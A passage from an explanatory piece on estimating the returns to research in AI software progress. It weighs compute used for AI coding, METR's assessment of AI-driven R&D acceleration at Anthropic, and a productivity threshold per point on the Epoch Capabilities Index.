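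Computing figures have a similar problem because they combine chips that run experiments with chips that run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this use out of their estimate because they did not know how much OpenAI spent on it and thought its share was probably still small.

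Even a small share can matter when it grows that fast. A 100-fold increase in six months is a continuous growth rate of 9.2 a year. If AI coding averaged 1% of research spending, including it would lower Cunningham and colleagues' r from 1 to about 0.93, and if it averaged 5%, to about 0.73. This is only a rough illustration, because their formula assumes that spending shares change slowly.

Acceleration creates an error in the other direction. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI help with research probably explained most of the change. The website Globaia points out that this is a subjective estimate for one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,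 so outsiders cannot check it.

The growth-rate ratio underestimates r when progress is speeding up. If the pace of software progress doubled within a year, β is 0.5 and total research input grew at a continuous rate of 1.5 a year, the Jones law implies that r is about 0.9 higher than the ratio. Leaving out AI labour has the opposite effect, making an estimate too high, and nobody has published the data needed to correct both errors.

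A faster pace also does not show that r is above 1. Suppose AI assistance makes the research input four times as large and λ is 0.5. Progress becomes twice as fast whether r is 0.5 or 2. If the input then stays at its new level, one more doubling of efficiency returns progress to its old pace when r is 0.5, but slows it by only 16% when r is 2. While companies are still adding staff and chips and handing more tasks to AI, progress can keep speeding up in both cases.

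Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, which measures how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. They count improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many AI benchmarks. They calculate that if r is 1, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing.

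Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. But they expect the gain per point to increase as AI improves.

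The threshold depends on r. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and inputs still triple, r is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, roughly the same as the reported gain. If efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the reported gain would exceed.
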